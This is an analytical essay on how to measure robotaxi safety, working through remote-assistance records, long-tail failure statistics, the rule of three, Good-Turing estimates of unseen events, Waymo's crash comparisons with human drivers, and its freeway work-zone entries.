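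Suppose a fleet's routes would have taken its cars past 1,000 traffic lights that had lost power in a month. A service restriction keeps the cars away from 600 of them. Of the 400 cars that reach one, 300 cross without help, 90 cross after a remote worker answers a question, and 10 have to be retrieved. The company could truthfully say that 97.5% of the cars that reached an unpowered light got through, but only 75% did so without help, and nobody knows how the cars would have handled the other 600 lights.

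To work out these shares for a real fleet, an outsider would need:

- the number of times the cars met each kind of unusual condition, including the times they needed no help
- every request for assistance, with its reason, the time to an answer and what the car did while it waited
- whether the answer changed the car's plan, and whether the car rejected it
- every long stop, with its place, length, cause and ending
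- every restriction, with its dates, area and reason, and the trips it prevented
- every visit by field staff, tow trucks or emergency crews to move a car

The California Public Utilities Commission already collects some of this information. It requires companies to report each stop of two minutes or more in which a car needs outside help, including the time, the place, what the car blocked and how the stop ended. For stops of 30 seconds or more, it requires only fleet totals. If a remote agent answers a car's question in ten seconds, the event doesn't count as a stoppage, so the records leave out the cases where remote assistance works best.

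The public gets even less information. Waymo at first withheld its figures for the power cut as trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the main totals three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

Waymo fairly objects to simple counts because a car may get advice it didn't need. Waymo told the commission that nobody can always be certain the help was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The company could rerun a random sample of those stops in closed-loop simulation without the advice, and publish how often the car carried on safely, waited or made a mistake.

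## Measuring how often unforeseen events remain

Even a complete record of every stop and request for help would cover only situations the cars have already met. The frequency of new situations must be estimated, and it depends on whether the remaining failures have a few causes or a great many.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

Suppose that fleet A has ten kinds of failure left, each of which happens once in a million miles. Fleet B has 100,000 kinds left, each of which happens once in 10 billion miles. Multiplying the number of kinds by the rate of each gives the total:

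A: 10 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,000

B: 100,000 × 1/10,000,000,000 = 1/100,000

Fleets A and B both fail once every 100,000 miles, so a passenger couldn't tell them apart, but engineers would soon notice a difference when they tried to reduce the failures. Fixing five kinds of failure halves fleet A's failure rate. Fixing 1,000 kinds in fleet B, which takes 200 times as much work, cuts its rate by 1%.

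Fleet B's engineers also have to find the failures before they can fix them. If a kind of failure happens at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it has happened at least once after n miles is 1 − e^(−rn). The table assumes that each company permanently fixes every kind of failure the first time it happens.

| Miles driven | Fleet A: kinds found | Fleet B: kinds found | Fleet B: miles per failure after the fixes |
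|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 63% | 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 10 million | Nearly all | 0.1% | 100,100 |
| 100 million | All | 1% | 101,000 |
| 1 billion | All | 9.5% | 110,500 |
| 10 billion | All | 63% | 272,000 |

At four million miles a week, 10 billion miles would take 48 years.

The argument comes from Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed the utility pole crash. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), he imagined a billion miles of testing with an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each will turn up about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the tests will reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those will only increase the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development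 process" might never make a car acceptably safe.

Nobody outside the companies knows which fleet a real one resembles, and Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Much depends on how widely each fix applies. When Theodoridis and colleagues taught a model to brake for pedestrians and cars, it also braked more often for animals, so one piece of training could remove thousands of fleet B's failures at once. But the table optimistically assumes that every fix works. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman points out that retraining sometimes fails, and cites Waymo's trouble with school buses.

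A growing fleet will also produce more incidents even if its software improves. Crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The rate matters more to a passenger, but a city that has to send fire crews around stalled cars will care about the total number of incidents.

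### How much a clean record proves

If a car fails at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without a failure is e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

If a car covers some distance without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about three failures over that distance, which is often called the rule of three. A reviewer who rides 300 miles without trouble can say only that the car probably fails less than once per 100 miles. Koopman advises testing for three to ten times the expected distance between mishaps, and the low end of that range is about the same multiple.

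Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this kind of calculation famous in 2016 with a paper on how many miles of driving it would take to demonstrate reliability. *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the paper's abstract and concludes from it that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers won't be enough and that other measures are needed.

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, or one per 45 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive three times that distance, about 136 million miles, without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower than the human rate. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the study period and had no fatal crashes, but that record is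 compatible with a rate of one per 17 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

Waymo has since driven much further, but its record is no longer clean. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit him and drove off, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but comparisons of this kind count every crash regardless of fault. With one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

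The formula also assumes that the miles contain the hazard in question. A fleet could drive 100 million miles and pass only 30 slabs of wet concrete. If it avoided all 30, n would be 30, and the cars might still drive into one slab in ten. A major software update also weakens the evidence, because the old software drove some of the miles.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

The rule of three puts a limit on failures in general. A second method estimates how many of the coming surprises will be of a new kind. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and *Outperforming Good-Turing* (2018) describes estimators of this type as still the most common in practice. The formula is very short:

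P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

The chance that the next surprise on the road is of a kind not yet in the log is about N₁/N, where N is the number of surprises in the log and N₁ is the number whose kind appears there only once. If one surprise is removed from the log at random, the chance that nothing like it remains is N₁/N, and the next surprise on the road is in nearly the same position as the one removed. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity being estimated the "missing mass", the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

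In Koopman's example, both fleets' logs would hold about 1,000 surprises after a billion miles. With 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any kind would appear just once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 entries would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate would be 99%. A company can therefore tell from its own log whether its surprises come from a few kinds or from many, even though the failure rate is the same in both cases.

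The result also converts to a rate per mile. If a fleet logs 200 surprises in 10 million miles and 80 of them are of a kind seen only once, 40% of future surprises should be of a new kind. The fleet has one surprise per 50,000 miles, so it should meet a new kind about once per 125,000 miles.

Compiling a reliable log is harder than calculating the estimate. Someone has to decide which surprises count as the same kind. If hitting a chain and hitting a gate are separate kinds, rather than both being "hit a thin barrier", the same log contains more one-offs and the estimate rises. The log also has to include surprises that the car failed to register, which outside complaints can help identify. Seven cars that enter the same closure shouldn't count as seven independent surprises. In a log of 20 surprises with ten one-offs, adding those seven entries would lower the estimate from 50% to 37%, even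 though the next surprise would be no more likely to be of a familiar kind.

Recall filings can't replace such a log, because each one groups events of the same kind. Waymo's recall over gates and chains covered at least 16 collisions, so counting it as a single unforeseen event would hide that the problem recurred.

A network may need more than one example of a condition to learn from it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adds a threshold to the method, so that it estimates the probability of conditions with too few examples as well as those with none. This suits driving better, because recording one slab of wet concrete may not help a company's cars avoid the next one.

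### Waymo's crash record

The best public evidence on the harm that remains is Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles that the cars drove with nobody at the wheel in five areas through June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had about 183 crashes with any injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or death, it reports about 3, which is 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had.

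The comparison works like this:

1. Waymo counts the injury crashes that it has reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault.
2. It calculates a human rate from police records and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raises the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.
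5. It compares the number of crashed vehicles per mile.

In the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues checked the result in a different way, by reading the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless and test vehicles from several companies and judging which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. From 2021 to 2024, its cars had 1.28 such crashes per million driverless miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on two crashes.

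The two studies use different crash rates for human drivers in San Francisco. The table shows injury crashes per million miles. The middle column divides the IIHS rate by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes, as Waymo does.

| City | Human rate in the IIHS study | With unreported crashes added | Human rate used by Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
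| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, unreported crashes account for the whole difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate for human drivers is still 3.6 times as high, probably because the IIHS study averages over the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo's weighting is probably fairer, but against the rate of 1.87, its reduction in San Francisco would be 64% instead of 90%, which would still be a large improvement on human drivers.

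Another problem, raised by Teoh and colleagues, is that 31 of the 64 Waymos in the driverless crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on having passengers, have also fallen by 82%.

They also warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe", since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to relying on total harm at all, because it can fall while the risk shifts to a different group of people.

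Waymo's figures show no such shift for pedestrians, whose injury crashes are down 93%, or for cyclists, whose injury crashes are down 86%. Waymo excludes freeways because it has too few miles there, so the figures don't measure the risk to the road crews California's regulator was trying to protect when it banned the cars from freeways.

### Fewer injuries and stranger mistakes

Human drivers mostly hurt people in familiar ways, such as speeding, running red lights or looking at a phone. Software doesn't get drunk or bored, so it can avoid most of those crashes, but it can still make mistakes that hardly any person would. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, and a robotaxi fleet covering the same distance has 150 of the familiar kind and 30 caused by these unusual mistakes. The fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes, but one in six of those that remain is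 of the unusual kind.

The mix of crashes can therefore look worse even as every type becomes rarer. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type whose rate falls by more than the total rate makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Waymo's injury crashes between vehicles at intersections are down 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes are down only 48%. Rear-end crashes have grown from about 17% of the total to 48%, although there are only about half as many of them. In most of these, the other vehicle hits the Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than the human rate.

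Many unusual failures injure nobody, so injury figures don't include them. The Cruise car that drove into wet concrete was empty, and Waymo says nobody was hurt in the US 101 roadworks. A car could repeatedly drive into wet concrete at low speed and still have a better injury record than human drivers, so a good injury record is weak evidence that a car can recognise wet concrete.

Koopman (2024) suggests that people judge each robotaxi crash by asking whether they would have avoided it. This test is a poor measure of total harm because it ignores the crashes that the software prevented, but it is better for finding gaps in what the software recognises. A car that drives past cones into a lane has the same fault whether the lane happens to be empty or full of workers.

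### One work zone in 29,000

The freeway closures show how easily a failure rate can mislead. Waymo's recall filing lists 13 entries in 38 days, and SFist reported the company's figure of more than 10,000 construction zones passed safely each day. Putting the two together gives

13 / (38 × 10,000) ≈ 1 in 29,000

The 13 entries were all on freeways, but the 10,000 daily passages include ordinary streets, where Waymo does most of its driving, so the rate on freeways is higher. It would be 1 in 2,900 if a tenth of the passages were on freeways, and 1 in 290 if a hundredth were. Waymo hasn't published the share. It also restricted freeway driving for part of the period, which would have lowered the number of freeway passages.

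The count of 13 is also uncertain. According to NHTSA's copy of the filing, Waymo's safety committee acted on "these and other events", but the others are not described. On the other hand, a period that begins and ends with a failure tends to exaggerate the rate, because it leaves out the weeks without failures on either side.

Clustering is a more serious problem than either. The 13 entries fell on only three dates and the cars share software, so they may represent three independent failures rather than 13. If there were 13 independent failures, the 95% range for the expected number in such a period is about 7 to 22. If there were three, the range is 0.6 to 8.8, with the top 14 times the bottom.

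A single average also hides the differences between work zones. The chance of a wrong entry may be close to zero at most of them, but close to one for every Waymo that arrives at a closure the software misreads. Potter reports that the company called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", which may be true of the closures, but three cars entered the same one.

The June fix may still have helped. Public reports describe one closure that Waymo's cars entered in the 134 days from 25 June, when the company began returning to freeways, to 5 November. Before the fix, cars entered closures on three dates in 38 days. But freeway service returned gradually, and without knowing how many closures the cars passed, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from better software.

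Waymo could supply a better figure by counting closures instead of cars. For each software version, it would publish how many different freeway closures its cars reached, how many of those at least one car entered, and what share of the cars did so. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 3,000 different closures with no wrong entries to show that fewer than one closure in 1,000 causes one. The closures would have to be different because repeated passes by the same one show little about how the cars handle others.
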